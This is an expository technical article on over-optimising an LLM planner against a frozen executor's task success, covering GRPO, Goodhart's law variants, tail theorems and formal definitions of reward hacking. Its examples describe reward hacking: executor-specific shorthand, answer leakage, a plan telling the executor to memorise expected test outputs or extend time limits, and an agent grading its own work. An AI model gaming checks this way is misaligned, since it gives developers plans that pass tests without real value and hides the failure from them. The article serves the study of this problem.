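# Over-optimising a planner against a fixed executor's task success

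## How a planner is trained on a fixed executor's success

Many AI agents divide a task between two components. A planner, usually a large language model, writes a plan in ordinary language. An executor, which may be another language model or a robot controller, carries out the plan by writing code, clicking through an application or moving an arm. Developers can improve such an agent by training only the planner. They keep the executor fixed, let it attempt the task with each plan, and reward the planner when the attempt succeeds.

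The reward in this arrangement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good plans the developers want. It measures whether one particular executor, working from the plan, passes one particular automatic check. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the real objective stops rising or starts to fall. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to become less useful once people turn it into a target. Enough training against one executor's success rate may produce plans that score well but are useful for little else. How serious this risk is depends on the details of the training.

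In a small programming problem, a program might receive a list of meetings with start and end times and have to return the smallest number of rooms that can hold them all. The planner receives the problem and writes a short plan: sort the start times and the end times, walk through both lists in order, add a room at each start, release one at each end, and return the highest count. The executor receives the problem and the plan, and writes the program. It is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same while the planner trains. Ten lists of meetings with known answers serve as the success check, which marks the executor's result as pass or fail. In other settings, the success check is an answer key or a judge model. The executor and the success check together make up the evaluator, because both are needed to score a plan.

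Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this system in *CoRe-Code*. Their planner writes several plans for a programming question, and a frozen coding model writes several programs from each plan. The planner's reward is the share of tests those programs pass, plus a smaller incentive for code that runs fast. They used this reward because there is no direct way to verify that a plan is good, but programs can be run.

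### One training step

In each training step, the planner writes several plans for the same problem, say four. The executor then writes five programs from each plan, because a language model that samples its output may produce a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. All twenty programs are then run against the tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two usual ways to turn test results into a reward. A binary reward counts a program only if it passes every test, while a pass-rate reward gives a program that passes nine tests out of ten a score of 0.9. If the four plans lead to 4, 3, 2 and 1 correct programs out of five, their rewards under the binary version are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

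The usual algorithm for the next stage is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares each plan's reward rᵢ with those of the other plans for the same problem and computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the wording of the first two plans more probable and the wording of the last two less probable, in proportion to these numbers. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability too far in one update. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the planner's output distribution has moved from its starting point, discourages large cumulative changes. The process then repeats with the next problem.

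The gradient is taken through the probability that the planner assigned to its own plan. The executor's result enters the calculation only as a score, so training the planner doesn't require access to the executor's weights. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train a small open model as an adviser to commercial models that are available to the researchers only through a paid API.

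The advantage also measures only how a plan scores relative to the others for the same problem. If all four plans score the same, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from the problem. If they differ, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the differences to a similar size, whether the rewards ran from 0.2 to 0.8 or from 0.48 to 0.52. The update strongly reinforces a plan that leads to one correct program in five when the other plans lead to none, regardless of why that plan did better.

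*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a planning agent for iPhone apps that earned 1 point for each step a judge model approved and 10 for completing the task, with no deductions and a limit of 30 steps. A run that completed the task in six approved steps earned 16 points, while one that took 25 approved steps without completing it earned 25, so GRPO favoured the failed run. The developers had to add explicit penalties for wrong actions and failed runs.

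When the reward does track success, the method improves results. In an ablation by Dou and colleagues, training only the planner raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 68.5% to 72.9% on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and from 8.9% to 9.7% on the much harder CodeForces competition problems. These modest gains came from the plans, since the coding model was unchanged.

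### Why developers freeze the executor

The plainest reason to keep the executor fixed is to save data and computing power. In *CODA*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent that could operate specialised scientific software, for which recordings of competent use are scarce. They paired a 32-billion-parameter planner with a 7-billion-parameter executor that was already good at turning an instruction such as "open the Time menu" into a click at the right coordinates. They judged that the clicking generalised well but the planning did not, so retraining the executor too would have wasted resources on a part that already worked. Training a separate planner for each of four applications brought average success to 14.4%, against 7.6% for the untrained planner model working alone. Training one general planner on those planners' successful runs then raised it to 21.0%.

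Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* that training their planner cost an eighth as much as applying reinforcement learning to the executor itself. The executor still has to run while the planner trains, though, and this can be the larger expense. Asawa and colleagues calculate that 20 passes through 200 training problems, with 8 pieces of advice per problem on each pass, would take 32,000 executor calls. They estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a leading commercial model, and they trained with cheaper models instead.

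Freezing the executor also makes it clear where an improvement came from. If planner and executor both change during training and the success rate rises, the cause could be better plans, better execution or the two adapting to each other. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) hold the executor fixed for this reason in *Correct Is Not Enough*, so that an improvement reflects more useful reasoning from the planner, not an executor that writes better final answers. The same argument equally supports freezing the planner and updating the executor, as Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) do when training robots in *Beyond Flat Policies*. They argue that a single success-or-failure signal at the end of a long run doesn't show whether planning or execution was responsible, and that a planner that kept changing would keep shifting the instructions the executor had learned to follow.

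Some developers train one model to both plan and execute. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnchor*, do this for web research. To separate credit for planning from credit for execution, they restrict one phase of updates to the opening plan, which a judge scores against a list of criteria. They isolated the plan because they had found that a wrong first step cut accuracy by 24 to 31% on three benchmarks.

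*Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines these motives in a system that answers research questions by searching the web. Qiao and colleagues first train the executor to follow plans while the planner stays frozen, then train the planner while the executor stays frozen. Once the agent is in use, only the planner keeps learning, which they justify by stable execution and reduced computation. Of the planner's reward, 70% depends on whether the final answer is correct and 20% on whether the first attempt was correct. The rest is for sensible use of a second attempt and correct formatting. The planner's reward rose more slowly during training than the executor's had. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the planner receiving feedback only indirectly, through how the executor carries out its plan.

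The last advantage of a separate planner is that it can be used with another executor. *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes its executor as a "frozen, swappable component" and reports that the trained planner helps several phone-operating models. Si and colleagues trained a planner with two versions of a small Llama model, and it raised GPT-5's average score on three sets of long tasks from 84.5 to 88.1. Asawa and colleagues trained an adviser with the inexpensive GPT-4.1 mini, and it raised the stronger GPT-5.2's score on a tax-calculation test from 67.2% to 85.6%. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, the adviser added 12.7 points to the score of the model it trained with but only 1.6 points to GPT-5, which had less room to improve.

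Developers freeze one executor partly so that they can later use a different one, but the training signal contains no information about that other executor.

### Measured success and true value

Two quantities make the problem precise. Measured success, S(p), is the probability that the fixed executor, given plan p, passes the success check. Developers estimate it by running the executor K times on the same plan and taking the fraction of passes, as Han and colleagues do. This estimate has a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/K). True value, V(p), is how well the plan serves the real objective, which includes its usefulness to other executors, on other tasks and by standards that the check does not test. For the meeting-room problem, that might mean code that stays fast on a list of a million meetings, or that a colleague can maintain. Developers would train on V(p) if they could compute it easily,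 but it has no formula.

Dou and colleagues present test results, as opposed to a learned model's rating of a plan, as a remedy for unreliable proxies. Tests are harder to game than such a rating, but S(p) is still a proxy, and it can differ from V(p) in four places.

The simplest source of error is running too few trials. If a plan's true pass rate is 50% and the executor runs it five times, the measured pass rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Among many such plans, some will look excellent by chance, and the training update will reinforce them.

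The check may also miss part of the goal. If none of the ten tests contains a meeting that starts at the minute another ends, a program that handles this case wrongly still gets full marks, and so does the plan behind it. Judge models make errors too. Sun and colleagues reward a plan when the executor's action resembles one from a run their judge considered clean and successful. On the scientific software they were training for, the best version of their judge had a precision of 69.5%, so roughly three in ten of the runs it approved had failed.

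A plain success reward can credit a plan for success it did not cause. Suppose the executor solves the meeting-room problem 85% of the time with no plan. A vague or irrelevant plan that does no harm will then also score about 0.85. Si and colleagues object to the plain success reward because a capable executor can fall back on its own planning, so a poor plan can still receive a high reward. The natural correction is to use uplift, the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it, which would be close to zero here.

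The remaining issue is that the executor changes between training and deployment. The invented figures below show how this can make the signal go wrong even with no noise and no fault in the tests.

| Plan | Pass rate with the training executor, S(p) | Pass rate with other executors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68% |
| B | 90% | 35% |

Plan A might explain the algorithm in terms that any competent programmer could use. Plan B might rely on an abbreviation or habit peculiar to the training executor. Plan B is then executor-specific, meaning that its benefit disappears with other executors. In a group of these two plans, GRPO gives B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1, so training favours B. The calculation does not include how well either plan works with other executors.

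Running each plan more times reduces the error from having too few trials, but it also makes B, the wrong choice, more likely to win. With five runs per plan, B scores higher about 66% of the time, the two tie 24% of the time, and A scores higher by luck in the remaining 10%. As the number of runs grows, B wins almost every time.

Whether B is the wrong choice depends on deployment. If the training executor will do all the work, B is the better plan. If it will do a fraction w of the work, A's average pass rate is 0.70w + 0.68(1 − w) and B's is 0.90w + 0.35(1 − w), and the two are equal at w ≈ 0.62. Below that, A is the better plan, even though training discouraged it. Si and colleagues and Asawa and colleagues report transfers that look more like plan A's than plan B's, so the table describes a possible outcome, not a typical one.

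The phrase "its own task success" can mean success as judged by an outside check, such as the tests in the running example, or success as judged by the agent itself. *Memory Intelligence Agent* uses both. In its supervised mode, a judge model compares the agent's answer with a known correct one. For questions without a known answer, Qiao and colleagues replace this comparison with a panel of three reviewers and a chair, modelled on academic peer review, which examines the reasoning, the sources and the completeness of the result. All four are instances of the same language model that manages the agent's memory, so in this second mode S(p) is the probability that the agent approves of its own work.

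## Goodhart's law and the argument for concern

Economists noticed that a measure can diverge from its purpose long before anyone trained a planner. Goodhart's law comes from *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a paper that Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia first published it the next year. The paper describes the trouble the British monetary authorities had in running a new system for managing money and credit, which they adopted in 1971. In its original form, the law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

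Goodhart's law originally concerned the link between the amount of money in an economy and its incomes and prices. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so each chose the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily and set a target for it. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a web page that reproduces an account in Goodhart's voice, many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, most severely for the measures that had become targets. The account calls the law a throwaway line based on limited observation. One explanation for the breakdown, which McIntyre (2000) quotes from an encyclopaedia, is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets that a target for the old types doesn't count.

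The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following an earlier version by Keith Hoskin. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities, but her wording applies equally well to a planner. The executor's success rate S(p) may be a fair guide to true value V(p) among the plans that an untrained planner writes, but training then makes S(p) the target.

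### Four ways a proxy can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic set-up, someone who cannot observe the goal keeps only the options whose proxy score reaches a threshold. For a planner, this means keeping only the plans with S(p) ≥ c, and optimising harder means raising c. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

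Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting plans for a high score selects for true value and also for whatever error separates the score from true value. Suppose that S = V + e, where V and e are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. (S is a standardised score in this example, so it can take any value.) The expected true value of a plan that scores s is then

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)) = s/2

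A plan that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. The best-scoring plan out of 100 will score about 3.5 on average and have a true value of about 1.8, whereas choosing by true value would have given 2.5. With 10,000 plans, the best-scoring plan scores about 5.4 and has a true value of about 2.7. In this kind of regressional Goodhart, the score overstates true value by more as the number of plans grows, but true value also keeps rising, so the plan with the highest score is still the best choice.

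The planner's version arises when the executor runs each plan only a few times. If the real pass rates of the candidate plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a plan that passes all five of its runs has an expected pass rate of 6/7, or about 86%. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of an earlier version of the classification, objects that the original law doesn't seem to have covered this sort of thing, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection is reasonable, because Goodhart was describing a relationship that broke down, while in the normal example the formula s/2 holds at every score.

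Extremal Goodhart fits the idea of a breakdown better. Manheim and Garrabrant define it as the failure that occurs when the proxy takes extreme values in circumstances very different from those in which people observed its relationship to the goal. The assumed relationship may have been an approximation that was accurate only in the range where people had data, or the relationship itself may change at some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

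Suppose a plan's true value V equals its pass rate S for pass rates up to 90%, and equals S − 0.5 above that. This could happen if plans can exceed 90% only by using shorthand specific to the executor. A developer who checks plans from the untrained planner, none of which passes more than 90% of the time, will find that V and S agree perfectly. If training then finds a plan with a pass rate of 95%, its true value will be 0.45. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, regard extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because weak optimisation may reveal no problem.

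Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a system and breaks or bypasses the causal link that made the proxy informative. This can happen when the intervention acts on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, a clear description of the algorithm helps both the training executor and other executors, so their success rates rise and fall together before training. Once every plan is as clear as it can be, any remaining differences in S(p) come from other sources, such as the training executor's habits, and no longer predict how other executors will do.

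An intervention can also act on a step between the goal and the proxy. Normally a sound plan leads to a correct program, which passes the tests. If the planner writes the finished program into the plan (answer leakage), the program passes whether or not the rest of the plan makes sense. Manheim and Garrabrant call an intervention metric manipulation if it sets the score and affects nothing else, as when a teacher alters a pupil's marks. An example would be a plan that tells the executor to store the ten expected answers and return them.

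*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example with a scorer, a learned model that predicts how good an answer is. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the scorer may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen to a planner if a model graded its plans directly. The category of this mistake depends on how the developer optimises. If the developer only samples plans and keeps the highest-scoring ones, nobody has intervened, and Manheim and Garrabrant would class the same mistake as regressional or extremal.

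Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. In one form, the agent knows which proxy the selector will use and makes the options that serve its own goal score well on it. To do this, a planner would need to have a goal other than producing good plans and to understand how developers choose among plans. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models they studied in 2022 to be capable of this, though they thought later ones might be.

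In the other form, the cobra effect, the selector's own reward creates the conflict. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Training a planner looks more like this, because the reward shapes what the planner tends to do. The breeders found a way to produce dead cobras that the authorities had not considered. Similarly, a planner might raise the pass rate by changing something the developers had treated as constant, such as the time limit on the tests, which the planner could instruct the executor to extend in its plan. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and the difference between these two forms supports that argument, because only the first requires a planner with prior aims.

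### Heavy-tailed errors

The classification doesn't determine how much damage a proxy can do. When the score is the goal plus an error, the damage depends heavily on how often the error takes extreme values. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Personal fortunes, unlike human heights, are heavy-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assume that the error is independent of the goal and calculate the correlation between measure and goal among only the top-scoring options. In a weak Goodhart effect this correlation falls to about zero, and further optimisation is useless. In a strong Goodhart effect it becomes negative, and further optimisation is harmful. Their results vary with the shapes of the two distributions:

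| Goal | Error | As selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and the goal stops improving |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy-tailed) | The correlation becomes negative, and the goal falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | The correlation approaches 1 |
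| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail than the goal's | The correlation becomes negative |

The negative correlation arises because a power-law error that has to be larger to reach a threshold tends to overshoot it by more. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the error's density falls with the fourth power of its size. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and such options score 15 on average when they do. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 9, and the average score among those that pass is 14.5, so the options with the higher goal value have the lower average score.

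A high overall correlation between measure and goal gives limited protection against over-optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is too low to justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14% of options.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, set out conditions under which strict selection achieves nothing at all. Their Theorem 5 concerns a true value V, an error X and a rule that accepts only options with X + V ≥ t. It has four conditions:

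- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X. When the sum of two draws is huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X: for some p > 1, tᵖ Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | X + V ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t rises, so options with the most extreme scores are on average no better than options picked at random. The paper's Theorem 6 covers the opposite case, in which expected true value rises without limit as selection becomes stricter. This happens if the error is independent, its tail falls off fast enough, and true value has no upper limit.

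Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty is not a reliable safeguard when the score is heavy-tailed. A model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero, because very rare, enormous scores are enough to raise the average.

Theorems 5 and 6 both assume that error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. In one of their counterexamples, true value V is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. Neither variable has a heavy tail, yet very high scores come almost entirely from options with V between −1 and 1, because only those options have any error to raise their scores. Further selection therefore does not favour options with V above 1. Kwa and colleagues found that open reward models seemed to have light tails,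 although Gao and colleagues had measured declining quality when they optimised hard against such models. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true value explains the discrepancy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They use "strong" for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum, and add a "benign" category, in which the correlation between measure and goal disappears but the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the effect is benign whatever the covariance between them. This variance condition also guarantees that measure and goal are positively correlated to begin with.

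Majka and El-Mhamdi then construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls to zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At high thresholds, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by about four if the error's tail parameter is 3, and by about eight if it is 4. This single constructed case shows that the link between error and goal can matter as much as the weight of the tail, but it doesn't indicate how often real proxies behave this way.

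### A success rate cannot exceed one

The heavy-tailed results do not apply to a planner trained on a success rate. S(p) lies between 0 and 1. If V(p) is on the same scale, for instance because it is the average pass rate of several executors on a fuller set of tests, the error lies between −1 and 1 and has no heavy tail. The threshold can't rise indefinitely either, since no plan scores above 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic effect they describe. Advantages remain bounded after GRPO's rescaling, since no plan in a group of N can have an advantage greater than √(N − 1), which is about 1.7 for a group of four.

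True value may have no such bounds. A plan could pass every test and also lead the executor to delete a customer's database. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the error is the difference between the measure and the goal, so it can have a long tail when the goal does, even if the measure doesn't. The error then depends on the goal, so their theorems that assume independence don't apply, and they describe this part of their discussion as speculative. Kwa and colleagues raise the related concern that if rewards are forced into a fixed range, a trading agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Similarly, with a pass mark, a plan that leads the executor to delete the database gets the same reward as a harmless one.

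The ceiling also creates a problem that the tail theorems do not address. This argument is based on how training works, not on a published result. Once many plans score 1, the signal cannot rank them, so the choice among them depends on the optimiser's biases. A search that stops at the first perfect plan will return whatever kind of plan the planner tends to write first. Under GRPO, a group of perfect scores provides no learning signal, so the planner's existing tendencies remain.

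With a KL penalty of strength β, the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence multiplies each plan's starting probability by exp(S(p)/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. All plans that score 1 have the same multiplier, so they keep the proportions they had in the starting model. If sound plans were nine times as common as exploitative ones in this group before training, they still are afterwards. Further optimisation doesn't change this ratio. Training favours the exploitative plans only if they score higher than the sound ones, though a slight difference is enough.

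### The argument in four premises

The general argument for concern therefore does not depend on heavy tails. It runs as follows:

1. S is an imperfect proxy for V.
2. Some plans have high S and low V.
3. The optimiser can reach those plans.
4. Nothing else in training penalises them.

More optimisation of S can therefore lower V. For this to follow, the second premise must mean that some low-value plans score higher than the good plans they compete with.

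An invented example, with every quantity between 0 and 1, illustrates the argument. Suppose the planner writes two kinds of plan. Sound plans have a measured success of 0.90, because the executor sometimes makes a mistake, and a true value of 0.90. Exploitative plans have a measured success of 0.99 and a true value of 0.30. Before training, one plan in ten is exploitative. The multiplier exp(S/β) then gives these results as the developer weakens the KL penalty and so lets the planner optimise harder:

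| Penalty strength β | Exploitative plans | Mean measured success | Mean true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 69% | 0.96 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.3 |

A difference of nine percentage points in measured success is enough to replace nearly all the sound plans. Whether anything like this happens in a real system depends on the premises, each of which can be challenged.

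The imperfection in premise 1 may be too small to matter. If the executor used in training is also the one deployed, and the tests are thorough, S and V may be almost the same.

One objection to premise 2 is that a plan in ordinary language that helps one competent executor will often help others too, as the transfer results of Si and colleagues and of Asawa and colleagues suggest. High-scoring plans of low value may then be very rare. But they could still exist, and theorems about hackable rewards show how hard it is to completely rule out cases where a higher-scoring plan has lower value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measure had a goal value of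 986, while the best version had 56,539. They caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

One objection to premise 3 is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only plans that the planner writes. If the planner has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain exploitative plan, that plan has only a 0.4% chance of appearing at least once in 4,000 samples. The objection is weaker if milder versions of the plan are common and earn a little extra reward, because training can then approach the full version in small steps.

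Premise 4 is often false as stated, because many training set-ups include a KL penalty, and developers can add other penalties or stop early. If V lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its mean to √(KL/2), with KL in nats, as in the table. At a KL divergence of 0.06, mean true value can fall by at most 0.17, and in the example it falls by 0.07. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 1, which is no tighter than the range of V itself. A KL penalty protects true value by keeping the planner close to where it started, so it also limits how much a developer can gain from training.

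In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further and call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that no developer can fully express an intention as a formal objective, and that limited models, finite data and imperfect optimisation add errors even if the objective is right. They hold that the conditions for a good outcome are narrow, so a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. They want a limit because nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to make outcomes worse.

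Their case for premise 1 applies to planners with little change, since a planner also trains on a finite set of problems. The step from an imperfect proxy to a strong effect by default is less secure here, because it relies on the theorems about tails, and a success rate has no heavy tail. Dependence between error and true value could still cause harm, but one would have to show this for the specific planner, executor and tests. Their point about the breaking point applies better to planners. In the example above, measured success rises at every step, so a developer who monitors only that figure has no sign that true value is falling.

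## When a proxy reverses the ranking of two planners

The second premise of the argument for concern was that some low-value plans score higher than the good plans they compete with. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) make this idea precise for reinforcement learning in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They ask whether any change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a training update changes a planner from one policy to another.

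Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards that policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if the proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. This is uninteresting when either reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same average, or when the two are equivalent, meaning they put all policies in the same order.

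Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a set of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner, so the reward is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A reward that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be either. A reward of 1 per room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the third room is then worth more than the other two together.

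### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The robot in these examples always cleans a definite set of rooms. If it can choose at random, even the safe proxy can reverse a ranking. Under the reward for the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets an average reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth more to the owner, at 1, but gets a reward of 0.

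Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The theorem assumes finite numbers of situations and actions. It holds because average reward is linear, being the sum of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action. Unless the two average rewards always rise and fall together, some small adjustment to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

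When a planner writes one plan for one problem and can give its plans any probabilities, S and V are equivalent only if V(p) = a·S(p) + b for every plan p, with a > 0. S and V can rank all the plans identically and still rank two planners differently. Suppose a sound plan has S = 1 and V = 1, a fragile plan has S = 0.9 and V = 0.5, and a useless plan has 0 for both. A planner that always writes the fragile plan has a measured success of 0.9 and a true value of 0.5. A planner that writes the sound plan 60% of the time and the useless plan 40% of the time has 0.6 for both, so its measured success is lower even though its true value is higher.

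Skalse and colleagues prove that considering only policies close to the best proxy score does not rule out reversals, and neither does considering only nearly deterministic ones. In the same example, a planner that writes the sound plan 90% of the time and the fragile plan 10% of the time has S = 0.99 and V = 0.95. One that writes the sound plan 97% of the time and the useless plan 3% of the time has 0.97 for both. The ranking is still reversed, but the difference in V is only 0.02. A planner that always writes the sound plan is best by both measures, so training on a hackable proxy can still produce the best planner.

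Safe proxies are more widely available when the set of policies is finite, as when a developer compares ten saved versions of a planner. Skalse and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that, for any true reward on such a set, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. The altered reward no longer distinguishes those policies, but it reverses no ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the theorem, which excludes sets of only two policies, for example. With two policies, any non-trivial proxy either agrees with a non-trivial true reward or reverses it. Even with the correction, the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, not that an executor's success rate is one.

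### Errors about what happens next

A planner can also go wrong when the reward is right but its predictions are wrong. Many robot planners rely on a world model, a learned system that predicts the results of each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability for this case by keeping the reward fixed and varying the transitions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Two transition models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that π earns more reward than π′ under one model and less under the other.

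As with rewards, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable on policy sets that contain an open set. The proof has to be different because a policy's average reward is not linear in the transition probabilities. It compares the directions in which small changes to a policy improve its results under each model. If the directions differ anywhere, some small change helps under one model and hurts under the other; otherwise, the two models rank all policies identically.

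The guarantee for finite sets does not carry over. The paper's counterexample has two situations and three policies. One policy earns a reward in both situations, one in only one, and one in neither. Their order is the same whatever the transitions are, so any unexploitable pair of models must be equivalent. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, even though no error in the model could mislead anyone in this case. It is an open question which extra conditions would restore the guarantee.

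Given any exploitable pair of models, one can construct a second reward function that forms a hackable pair with the original one in the true environment. This function rewards the actions that π′ takes more often than π and penalises those it takes less often. However, a hackable pair of reward functions does not always give an exploitable pair of models. For example, if one function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue one, the pair is hackable. But if both buttons are always available and the reward depends only on which one is pressed, no error in predicting what happens next can change which policy gets more reward.

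A relaxed definition ignores small reversals. A pair of models is ε-exploitable if π and π′ differ by more than ε under each model, in opposite directions. Let δ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outcomes. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the planner multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Its effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) steps. No pair of policies produces a reversal larger than ε if this horizon is at most

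H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 4 steps for δ = 0.1. A simpler and stricter rule keeps the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 and about 3 steps respectively.

The formula gives the best possible guarantee based on ε and δ alone, but many pairs of models have much smaller reversals than it allows. The paper includes two exploitable pairs with an effective horizon of 10 steps. The first has δ = 0.81 and the second has δ = 0.64, so the formula allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5. The largest actual reversal was 0.66 for the first pair and 4.35 for the second, even though the first pair has the larger δ.

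### Where the executor fits in

None of these theorems is about a planner that writes instructions for a frozen executor, so applying them to one is an inference. Which theorems apply depends on how often the planner acts.

If the planner writes one plan per task, the plan is a single action, and the task then ends. The executor and the success check determine the reward for that action, so changing the executor changes the reward function, and the results on hacking apply. If the planner writes an instruction, sees what the executor did and then writes another, the executor helps determine the situation the planner faces next. Changing the executor then changes the transitions, and the results on exploitation apply.

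In an invented example, an office agent has to move a table from a report into a spreadsheet, using one of two plans and one of two executors. The staged plan has three instructions and succeeds only if the executor carries out all of them correctly.

| Plan | Success with executor X | Success with executor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: one instruction to move the whole table | 90% | 50% |
| Staged: three smaller instructions | 0.92³ ≈ 78% | 0.90³ ≈ 73% |

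A planner that chooses the direct plan with probability q succeeds at a rate of about 0.78 + 0.12q with executor X and 0.73 − 0.23q with executor Y, so raising q helps with X but hurts with Y. Training with X pushes q towards 1, where Y succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 73% under the staged plan. The two executors give a hackable pair of rewards if the planner writes all its instructions at the start, and an exploitable pair of transition models if it gives them one at a time and observes the result. The reversal counts as ε-exploitation for any ε below 0.12, the smaller of the two gaps in success rate between the plans.

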